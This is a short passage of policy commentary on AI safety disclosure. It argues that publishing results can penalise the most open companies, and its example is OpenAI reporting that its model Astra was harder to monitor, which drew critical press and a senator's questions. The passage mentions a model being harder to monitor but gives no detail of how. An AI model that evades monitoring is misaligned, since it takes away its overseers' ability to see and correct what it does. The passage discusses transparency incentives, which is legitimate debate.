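Disclosure could also put honest companies at a disadvantage. When OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, it drew critical press coverage and questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. A company that had measured less would have had less to report and might have avoided both. If only some companies publish their results, the most open ones may look the most dangerous, which gives the others a reason to withhold theirs.
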